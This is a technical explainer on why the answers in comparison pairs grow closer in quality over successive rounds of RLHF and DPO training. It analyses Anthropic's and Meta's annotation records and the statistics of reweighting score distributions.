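# Why Comparison Pairs Grow Closer in Quality During Iterative Preference Training

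## How iterative preference training produces its own comparison pairs

Preference training uses human judgements about which of two answers is better to train a language model. Developers adopted it partly because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which several companies that build chat assistants run in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the current model writes pairs of answers, people choose between them, and the choices train the next model. The pairs therefore change as the model does. Two answers from a weak model often differ a good deal in quality, while two from a strong model tend to be closer. Developers who kept records found later comparisons harder than earlier ones.

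The *policy* is the language model being trained, which generates answers to prompts. A *round* is one cycle of sampling answers, collecting preferences and updating the models.

### One round, step by step

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail such a loop at the AI company Anthropic. A crowdworker typed a message, such as a question or a request for help with a letter, and received two answers. The answers differed because a language model picks its words at random from a probability distribution. The crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest answer, and the conversation continued from there, with a new pair at each turn. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

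The developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model* (Anthropic's paper calls it a preference model), which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The policy then writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each one in place of the crowdworkers. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This allows far more training than people could supervise. Anthropic's team used 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

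The developers then deploy the new policy in the chat interface, and the crowdworkers resume their conversations. Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the existing 96,000. Each time, the team merged the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new models instead of continuing from the previous week's. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds for its Llama 3 models and collected new preference annotations in each.

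### From choices to scores

A choice between two answers carries no number. To get one, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

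The function σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives a 50% preference, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the preference, so only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

The reward model learns its scores from the same formula. For each pair, with *w* the answer the person chose and *l* the other, the loss is

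$$-\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31; if the rejected answer leads by 1, it rises to 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the model to rank answers as people did and to assign a large lead only where people were nearly unanimous. The score differences therefore also predict how often people will prefer one answer to the other. When Bai and colleagues compared these predictions with people's actual choices, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very closely, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

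*Reward-model accuracy* is a cruder measure, the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Random guessing would give 50%. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report that accuracy is usually around 70% in practice, and they take this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model is too simple. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences, which people sometimes have, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But 70% accuracy is weak evidence that the model is too simple, because human choices on close pairs are partly random and even a perfect reward model would miss some of them. Their direct test is more persuasive. On reasoning questions, a model that took both answers at once, without the Bradley-Terry assumption, reached 94.8% accuracy, against 87.8%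 for a Bradley-Terry reward model built from the same base model and data. On chat and safety questions, the two were within two points of each other.

### Why developers do not simply reuse the first batch

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those in its training data, and preference training is meant to change the language model's answers. This makes it a problem to collect one large batch of human comparisons and train on it until the gains stop, though the approach is appealing because comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

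Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward model can reproduce human judgement everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the answers in the data, which came from the original policy. After a few updates the policy produces different answers, which a reward model with other parameters would fit better. Even unlimited labels on the old answers cannot close this gap, because they only improve the fit to those answers. The result is *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the mismatch between the reward model and the new answers the *reward-model generalization gap* and lists what the policy may find that was rare in the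 comparison data, such as styles, lengths, formats and loopholes.

The distances involved are large. Ye and colleagues, reading a figure in Anthropic's paper, estimated that a policy in RLHF comes to assign its answers, on average, more than e²⁵ times the probability that the starting model gave them. That is a factor of some 70 billion. (Ratios for whole answers run to such sizes because they multiply over every word.)

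Anthropic worried that its reward models were least reliable at high scores, where the data held few examples. New comparisons of answers from the latest policy would add examples there. To test whether this helped, the team trained two policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original model, and the other used a dataset of the same size drawn evenly from three sources: the original model, a version that picked its best answer from several, and the weekly updated policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The amount of data can't explain this result, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of the picked answers.

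There is also a theoretical case for fresh pairs that doesn't involve reward models. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared a learner that gets all its pairs from the initial policy with one that samples each batch from its latest policy. To reduce the error to ε, the first learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², and the second needs a number proportional to ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 against about 5, each multiplied by the same constant. The second learner needs fewer labels because each update moves its policy towards the target, so the next batch contains more of the relevant answers. The proof assumes exact Bradley-Terry preferences, a simplified class of policies and batches above a minimum size, and real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The result also implies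 that later labels are more useful, which seems at odds with the finding that later comparisons are harder.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old pairs instead of collecting new human labels. They multiply each pair's loss by the probability that the current policy would produce those two answers, divided by the probability that the original policy would. This beat standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Ratios as large as those Ye and colleagues report are a problem for this method because a few pairs can outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues note that weighted estimates are noisier and describe a way to make the weights more even.

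Developers usually keep the old pairs. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested updating the reward model on early pairs alone, on pairs comparing the updated policy with its predecessor, and on both together. Using both gave the best policy. Similarly, Meta trained its Llama 3 reward model on all the comparisons available at the time and restricted only the policy update to the latest batches.

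### Best-of-n sampling and DPO

*Best-of-n sampling*, also called rejection sampling, is one of two techniques that change where comparison pairs come from and how developers use them. It draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This improves the output without changing the policy. Anthropic used it in its chat interface, usually with n = 16, before its RLHF policies were ready. Meta drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one.

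*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, removes the separate reward model from the policy update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the reinforcement learning problem described above, in which the policy seeks a high score and pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a fixed reference model. That problem has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by e raised to the power r/β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Run backwards, the solution turns any policy into a scoring function. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers the constant cancels. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

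$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and *m* is the quantity that *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the DPO margin. Meta used β = 0.1 for Llama 3, so a margin of 10 corresponds to a predicted 73% probability that people will prefer the chosen answer. The margin also determines how strongly each pair affects the policy's update.

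DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it also has the problem of stale data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common fix, online DPO, in which the current policy writes K answers to a prompt at every step, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the new pair. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a batch version with the same kind of selection and gives as a drawback that every round requires new answers and new annotation. In both versions, a model supplies the preference where Anthropic used a crowdworker, and the selection favours pairs that are far apart in quality, at least by that model's scores.

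### What "on-policy" can mean

Researchers call a pair *on-policy* when its answers come from the policy being trained, but they use the term for three different arrangements.

In the strictest form of iterative preference training, which Kim and colleagues analyse, both answers are sampled independently from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Any difference in quality between them is therefore due to chance.

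For its weekly data collection, Anthropic often deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and from different weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, and the team feared that its data would become less varied too. A crowdworker might compare two answers from the same snapshot or from different ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for online DPO, also allows for slightly older policies, describing preferences from "the current (or a recent) policy". When the answers in a pair come from different snapshots, some of the difference between them can reflect progress in training.

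The third arrangement deliberately compares two variants of a model. For every Llama 3 prompt, Meta sampled one answer from each of two models, which could differ in training data and recipe. Ye and colleagues paired the policy with its own best-of-4 version to widen the difference. That version stays close to the policy. By their bound, its KL divergence from the policy is at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, while a full RLHF run reaches 25 or more. A developer who pairs variants can maintain a difference in quality however good the policy becomes.

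Here, an *on-policy pair* is two answers to the same prompt that both come from the current policy or very recent versions of it. Deliberately mismatched pairs are a separate case.

### Measuring the quality gap

The *quality gap* is the difference in quality between the two answers of a pair. Nobody observes it directly, and developers have three substitutes.

*Preference strength* is the annotator's rating of how much better the chosen answer is. Llama 3's annotators rated it on four levels, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels, whereas Anthropic dropped only the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. The quality gap in the pairs a developer collects can therefore differ a good deal from the gap in the pairs it trains on.

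Another measure is the difference between the scores that a reward model or some other outside judge assigns to the two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this measures how *reliably* people prefer one answer, whereas preference strength measures how *much* they prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone will choose the clean one but call it only marginally better, so the score difference should be large even though the preference is weak. On a contested political question, half the annotators can find the first answer significantly better and half the second, so the score difference is close to zero even though the preferences are strong.

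Outside judges also disagree with each other. Meta graded individual training examples both with its reward model and by prompting a Llama model for a rating. It reported "high disagreement rates" between the two methods and kept any example that either one rated highly. Comparing rounds is also difficult because developers retrain the reward model as they go, and score differences from the first week and the fifth are comparable only if the same model produced both.

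The remaining substitute is the policy's own margin, *m* in the DPO formula, which requires no extra computation during training but is the least reliable guide to quality. A DPO run normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the margin is initially zero for every pair, even when one answer is much better than the other. It then grows during training on the pairs the policy is learning to separate. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the margin can grow even while the policy makes both answers less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. A wide margin therefore reflects what the policy has learned about a pair, and two answers that an annotator could hardly tell apart may end up with one.

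## What Anthropic and Meta recorded from round to round

Anthropic and Meta published the fullest accounts of how comparisons changed as their models improved. Anthropic tested one reward model on comparisons from three stages of its project and found it less accurate on the later stages. Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen answer was, and over fourteen weekly batches their ratings moved towards "negligibly better / unsure". Both companies attributed these changes to better models, but new annotators also joined, answers grew longer, Meta asked for harder prompts, and Anthropic changed how it sampled pairs.

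### Anthropic, April 2022

Bai and colleagues sorted their helpfulness comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the answers. The answers in the *base set* came from a 52-billion-parameter language model that had not yet been trained on preference data. To make this model, the team recorded a plain language model's next-word predictions on text that followed sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without the conversations. The copy performed about as well as a plain model with a good prompt.

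For the *best-of-n set*, the team applied best-of-n sampling to the same model, using a reward model trained on the base set. The *weekly set* contained answers from the weekly RLHF policies. The team then trained a final reward model on all three sets and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons from each.

| Set | Who wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
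|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Model trained to imitate a good prompt | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n | The same model, usually best of 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Weekly | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model also gave higher scores to each successive set of answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that "distinguishing among higher quality samples is becoming more challenging". They saw this as good news, because a reward model trained on comparisons between good answers can learn finer distinctions.

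The fall in accuracy is too large to be chance. The team held out 5% of its earlier data for testing. If it did the same with the weekly set, the three accuracies come from roughly 2,200, 2,600 and 1,100 comparisons, and the seven-point drop from the base set to the weekly set is about four times its standard error. The last drop, from 70% to 67%, is less than twice its standard error. Comparisons from the same conversation also aren't independent, so that drop alone is weak evidence of a decline.

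A reward model can also do badly on a new batch because it hasn't trained on similar data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving conversational models in a live product, gives reward model accuracies on batches the models had not trained on. These were about 55–60% for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on a batch improved once the developers added it to the training data. Anthropic's final reward model had trained on all three sets, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its falling accuracy.

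A shortage of data doesn't explain the first drop, because the best-of-n set was the largest of the three. The weekly set was the smallest, and the shortage may have cost some accuracy there. It probably didn't cost much. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for accuracy on their helpfulness data, and by that formula halving the training set costs about one point. (The formula describes the size of a whole training set, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of having few examples of one kind.)

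The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much closer the pairs became. A score difference of 1.05 corresponds to 74% agreement, and a difference of 0.71 to 67%. If the reward model's scores were equally reliable on all three sets, and every pair in a set had the same score difference, that difference would have shrunk by about a third between the base set and the weekly set. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the entire loss of accuracy to closer answers, and Bai and colleagues found their reward models less reliable at high scores, where the later answers lie.

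The evidence that the answers themselves improved is better, but the rising scores came from the team's own reward model. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training did see improvement, but considerably less than the reward model had predicted. Part of the mismatch arose because the reward model had scored single answers to existing conversations, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the models wrote whole conversations. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred policies trained with the weekly data to those trained without it, including in the equal-sized experiment described earlier.

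All of this concerns helpfulness. Anthropic also collected *red-teaming* comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair, but the weekly set included none of these.

### Meta, July 2023

Meta's record for Llama 2 measures the quality gap more directly, because it includes how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other. As *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated the choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches and, like Anthropic, wanted new ones from the latest policy before each round of tuning.

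The batches grew about 45-fold. Four of the fourteen show the pattern:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens in a prompt | Average tokens in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 25 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 47 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 31 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 32 | 259 |

Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total. They attribute the growth in comparisons to new annotators and to existing ones working faster as they got used to the task.

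Touvron and colleagues report that over the same batches, the share of pairs with similar answers, such as those rated "negligibly better / unsure", rose "dramatically", while the share with strong preferences, such as "significantly better", fell. They attribute this to better versions of the model writing the answers over time, which made it difficult for annotators to choose between "two equally high-quality responses".

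Meta collected most of its labels when annotators had the weakest preferences. The last four batches contain 55% of all the comparisons, and the first seven contain only 20%.

A separate part of the Llama 2 project supports the link between similar models and uncertain judges. To compare its finished models with competitors, Meta had three annotators rate each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower when the two models had similar win rates, as with Llama 2's largest chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model was clearly stronger. Because the models were finished, the result doesn't depend on changes from week to week. However, it concerns differences between models, and two answers from a single policy can differ a good deal on one prompt and hardly at all on the next.

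The lowest rating is also ambiguous, because "negligibly better" describes the answers and "unsure" describes the annotator. An annotator would probably give this rating both to two equally charming poems and to two mathematical arguments they couldn't follow, even if one argument was correct and the other wrong. The rising share of this rating is therefore good evidence that annotators found it harder to choose, but weaker evidence that the answers were closer in quality.

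### Changes in who judged

Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The team judged these people mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were and kept the best, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. It didn't select people for agreement with its own researchers, which it later measured at only about 63%. It also recruited workers from a second platform.

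Bai and colleagues expected that crowdworker quality probably improved during the project. Better judges would make more consistent choices, which should be easier for a reward model to predict. This change would have raised accuracy on the weekly set, but accuracy fell. The team discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. These may have been harder to judge, which could have lowered accuracy. Bai and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

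At Meta the staffing changed much more. Weekly volume grew 45-fold, which required many new annotators, and new annotators may well be unsure more often than experienced ones. Experience could have the same effect if annotators came to work faster and read less carefully, or if they learned to reserve "significantly better" for extreme cases. The best check would be to have annotators from different weeks rate the same pairs. Changes to the written instructions could also cause drift. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that its annotation guidelines stayed nearly constant and gives this as the reason that new batches could improve a reward model with little loss of accuracy on old ones.

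### Longer answers and harder prompts

The average answer in Meta's last batch was 63% longer than in its first. Longer answers could make the ratings stronger or weaker. Two long answers have more room to differ, but they also take longer to read, and the annotator may be undecided because each is better in some respects. Meta's data could partly separate the effect of length from that of improvement, because answers did not grow steadily. They averaged 159 tokens in the first batch and 163 in the fifth, with higher averages in between. If the ratings weakened between the first and fifth batches, length is an unlikely cause.

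Longer conversations are a less likely explanation. Touvron and colleagues say they collected more multi-turn samples to make the data more complex, but the average number of turns ended about where it began, after dipping to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth batches.

The prompts are a more serious problem for Meta's explanation, because Meta made them harder on purpose. It asked annotators for relatively simple prompts with the first model, then moved them towards more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. In Meta's helpfulness data, the median and maximum reward-model scores of sampled answers to each batch's prompts fell over time, and the team inferred that recent prompts were harder on average.

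Harder prompts don't necessarily produce closer pairs. A policy that solves a difficult problem half the time will often write one right answer and one wrong one, which differ greatly in quality. On simple prompts, both answers will usually be fine. But a policy can also fail a very hard prompt twice, and an annotator may not be able to tell which of two complicated answers is better. It is unknown which of these effects was stronger in Llama 2's data.

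The falling scores are also hard to reconcile with the phrase "equally high-quality". If answers to later prompts scored lower, some of the close pairs in the late batches may have been two similarly flawed answers to difficult questions. Those pairs would still be close and hard to judge, but as much because of the prompts as because the policy had improved.

A change in the mix of tasks could have had a similar effect. Meta's batch statistics combine helpfulness comparisons with safety comparisons, in which annotators wrote adversarial prompts. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred answer was safe, while in 47% both answers were safe and in 35% both were unsafe. If the proportion of safety comparisons changed over the fourteen weeks, the ratings could have changed too, even if pairs of each type had stayed the same.

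### How the teams paired and filtered answers

The rise in weak preferences is more striking because Meta formed its pairs in ways that should tend to make the two answers differ. To diversify the data, the team drew each pair from two different variants of the model and also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words.

After each update, Meta used both the new model and the previous one to write answers for the next batch, which also let the team compare the two models. When a pair has one answer from each, the difference in quality depends on how much the model improved in that update. If early updates brought large gains and later ones smaller gains, the pairs would grow closer over time, even if answers from any single version varied as much as ever. This would still be an effect of training, but a different one from the effect Meta describes,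 and it would appear as a sudden change whenever a new version came into use. The team trained five successive RLHF versions, so its fourteen batches could in principle reveal such changes.

Anthropic's sampling changed in a way that should also have widened the gap. At first, only the prompt-imitating model was available, so nearly all pairs in the base set were two samples from the same model. In the final phase, when several RLHF snapshots were running at once, the team also included comparisons between different models, which it had collected to track progress. Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model are easier to judge, on average, than pairs from a single model. Including them should have raised accuracy on the later sets, so they cannot explain the fall and may have hidden some of it.

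Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest and unsure preferences. If these became more common, as they did at Meta, the filter removed more pairs from the later sets and made those sets look easier than the pairs people actually saw. Accuracy across all the pairs Anthropic collected may therefore have fallen by more than seven points.

The same difference in filtering complicates any comparison between the companies. Meta's helpfulness reward model, which it trained mostly on its own data, scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness test set and 72.0% on Anthropic's. Some of that nine-point difference must come from Meta's decision to keep "negligibly better / unsure" pairs in its test set, since its reward models did worst on those pairs. The scores alone therefore don't establish that Llama 2 was the better model and so produced answers closer in quality.

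Removing the weakest preferences doesn't remove all the close pairs, either. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured each pair in Anthropic's released training data by the mean difference between the reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Many of the means were near zero, and some were negative, which may indicate that the crowdworker picked the worse answer. As a check, the researchers sorted the pairs by score difference, split them into 20 groups, and compared the original labels with GPT-4's choices. The two agreed more often when the score difference was larger. By this measure, many pairs were nearly tied even though crowdworkers had claimed a real preference. The analysis combines all the training pairs, so it doesn't show whether the later ones were closer.

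### Rising standards

Annotators may also come to expect more as models improve. Bai and colleagues suggested this when their crowdworkers, who had mostly been talking to better, RLHF-trained models, separated Anthropic's models less sharply than in an earlier experiment. They thought, however, that the main difference was a change in the sampling method.

Measuring this effect requires data from people judging the same models over a long period. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses such data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Many models on the site never changed, because their developers had published them as dated versions or released their weights. The paper analyses 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these unchanged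 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts explain little of this, because the trend was still 1.57 points a month when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length. The rise also wasn't simply due to a change in who was voting. It was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month (by network address, which identifies people imperfectly). New voters in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than new voters in 2023.

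Judgements about which answer was better changed much less. The share of ties stayed flat (−0.09 points a month, standard error 0.22). In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change either. The extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner.

The most useful finding for interpreting Meta's record is that the share of ties between unchanged models stayed flat on Chatbot Arena. It should have risen if people became more inclined to call two answers equal merely with time and experience. This counts against the idea that Meta's annotators would have drifted towards "negligibly better / unsure" even if the answers had stayed the same.

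Rising standards could still have affected Meta's ratings in another way. Meta's annotators could not reject both answers, so an annotator who disliked both had to choose one, and "negligibly better / unsure" was the natural rating for that choice. The fourteen weekly batches cover about three months. At the Chatbot Arena rate, rejections would have risen by five or six points in that time, so this effect could have added at most that much to that rating's share. Touvron and colleagues call the shift in ratings dramatic, so it was presumably larger.

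That estimate assumes that standards rise over time, but they may instead rise with the quality of the models people use. The two are almost impossible to separate on Chatbot Arena, because the average quality of the models improved in nearly a straight line over the period. Meta's annotators worked with a model that improved every few weeks, and paid annotators who see hundreds of its answers might adjust faster than visitors to a website. Chen and colleagues note that their voters chose to take part and don't represent the general population, let alone a professional workforce. Chatbot Arena also doesn't record how strongly voters prefer an answer, so the study can't establish whether people's idea of "significantly better" becomes more demanding.

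Standards explain less of Anthropic's result, since reward-model accuracy depends only on which answer people chose. If people choose the stronger model as consistently as before, their choices should be as predictable as before. Anthropic also dropped unsure comparisons, much as the Chatbot Arena analysis set aside ties and rejections before calculating the stronger model's share. However, in the first months of the Arena data, that share fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it remained 4 to 6 points below that level. Votes were few in those months and covered a small set of early models, so the decline is hard to interpret, but it is large enough to leave some doubt.

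### Llama 3

Meta again changed several things at once when it trained Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta made prompts more complex after each round to target the model's weak areas, and both prompts and answers were longer on average than they had been for Llama 2. If close pairs became more common over Llama 3's six rounds, it would also be unclear how much of the rise came from changes in prompts and length.

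The ratings aren't directly comparable with those for Llama 2 because Meta reworded the scale, changing the lowest level to "marginally better" and dropping the word "unsure". On paper, the lowest level no longer covers both small differences and indecision, but annotators who can't decide must still pick a rating. Meta also added a step in which annotators could edit the answer they had chosen to improve it. An edited answer can be clearly better than both originals even when the originals are nearly equal.

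Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which one response was rated "significantly better" or "better" than the other, so it paid for annotations of closer pairs that it did not use. In such a pipeline, the share of annotations filtered out in each round measures how common close pairs are, without requiring a reward model.

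## Why the gap narrows, and when it does not

Anthropic and Meta both attributed the closer pairs to better models, but a model's average answer could improve while its best and worst answers stayed as far apart as before. On-policy pairs grow closer only if training shrinks the spread of quality among the answers a policy might give to the same prompt. Training often does this, but under some conditions the spread stays the same or grows.

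### How training changes the spread of scores

Take one prompt and all the answers the policy could give to it, each with a fixed score *r*. The exact solution from which DPO starts gives their probabilities after training. Writing *t* for 1/β, so that a larger *t* means stronger training, it is

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}}{Z(t)}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty is on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the starting model did. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the same formula also gives the best average score a policy can reach within a fixed budget of KL divergence.

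The same weighting, e^(tr), appears in repeated retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that train on the outputs people pick, as when users of an image generator choose one picture out of four. It assumes that people pick an output with probability proportional to e^r, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. If people choose from a very large number of options, each round of retraining multiplies the probabilities by e^r. After *t* rounds they have been multiplied by e^(tr), so *t* can be read as the number of rounds.

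When *t* increases slightly, answers that score above the current average *m* gain probability and answers below it lose some, each in proportion to its distance from *m*. A few lines of algebra then give

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = V, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - m)^3\big]$$

where *V* is the variance of the scores. The average rises at a rate equal to the variance, and the variance changes at a rate equal to the *third central moment*, the average cubed distance from the mean. Cubing preserves the sign, so a long tail of unusually bad answers makes this moment negative and a long tail of unusually good ones makes it positive.

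Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the variance equals half the average squared score difference between two independent samples. The typical score gap within an on-policy pair is therefore about 1.4 times the standard deviation. This gap narrows only while the third central moment of the scores is negative. If most answers are good and a few are terrible, training removes the terrible ones, leaving answers that are closer together. But if most are mediocre and a few are excellent, training shifts probability towards the excellent ones and the gap widens.

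A normal distribution is symmetric, so its third central moment is zero. Reweighting shifts the distribution up by *t* times its variance without changing its shape. Two answers from the improved policy are therefore as far apart in score, on average, as two from the original. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then find later comparisons no harder than early ones, however much the answers had improved.

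Real quality usually has an upper limit, though, unlike a normal distribution. Suppose a prompt has a best possible score, and answers fall short of it by amounts that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that most answers are close to the limit and a few are far below. Reweighting keeps the distribution exponential but reduces the average shortfall to 1/(1 + t). The standard deviation equals the average shortfall, so it halves at t = 1 and falls to a quarter of its original value at t = 3.

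Some narrowing is unavoidable if scores have an upper limit. The average score rises at a rate equal to the variance, so the variance summed over all of training can't exceed the distance from the starting average to that limit. The variance must therefore shrink toward zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for retraining on the outputs people pick, assuming such a limit and a starting model that sometimes scores close to it.

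That assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks. There are only finitely many answers below a given length, and a language model gives each of them some probability, so every prompt has a best answer that the policy could in principle write. But the proof concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds, and a policy might need far more rounds than any developer runs to get near an answer it would write once in a trillion attempts. A decent policy immediately reaches the best answer to a question about a capital city, but probably no policy has come close to the best answer to a request for a short story.

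Developers can also stop the narrowing by mixing older answers into the training data. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a version in which a fixed share of each round's data comes from a reference model. If that share is half, the variance can't fall below half the reference model's, so the standard deviation stays at or above about 71% of its original value. Average scores still improve. Meta mixed in older answers for a different reason. Touvron and colleagues report that the third RLHF version of Llama 2, trained only on samples from the second, had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best samples from all earlier ones, and the problem went away.

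When each round starts from the same model, as Anthropic's did, the reweighting doesn't accumulate from round to round. A further round then narrows the spread only if the new run optimizes further than the last one or the new reward model separates the answers differently.

### Right-or-wrong answers and harder prompts

Arithmetic problems and coding tasks often have answers that are simply right or wrong. If a policy solves such a problem with probability *p*, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p):

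| Chance of solving the problem | Both answers wrong | One right, one wrong | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the success rate p rises, the gap first widens and then narrows. This agrees with the general formula, because the third central moment is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which changes sign at p = 1/2. A policy that improves from 0.3 to 0.7 more than doubles its success rate but produces the same share of mixed pairs. Most of the narrowing happens between 0.7 and 0.99.

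This kind of narrowing differs from narrowing near a ceiling of graded scores. A pair with one right and one wrong answer is as easy to judge at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.3, but such pairs are rarer at 0.99, and the rest are ties. If annotators could check every answer, they would still rate some choices "significantly better" and a growing share "negligibly better / unsure", with few ratings in between. When all answers drift gradually closer, the middle ratings should grow first. The full distribution of ratings in each batch, not just the shares at the extremes, would help distinguish the two patterns.

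The same formula quantifies the two opposite effects that harder prompts, such as Meta's, can have. If annotators switch from problems the policy solves 99% of the time to ones it solves half the time, the share of mixed pairs rises from 2% to 50%. If they switch to problems it solves 2% of the time, the share rises only to 4%.

The average success rate over a batch is a poor predictor of how many pairs are mixed. If a policy has a 50% chance on every problem, half of its pairs are mixed. If it solves half the problems 98% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, its average is also 50%, but only 4% of its pairs are mixed. Making a batch harder may therefore not widen the gap if the policy never solves the added problems.

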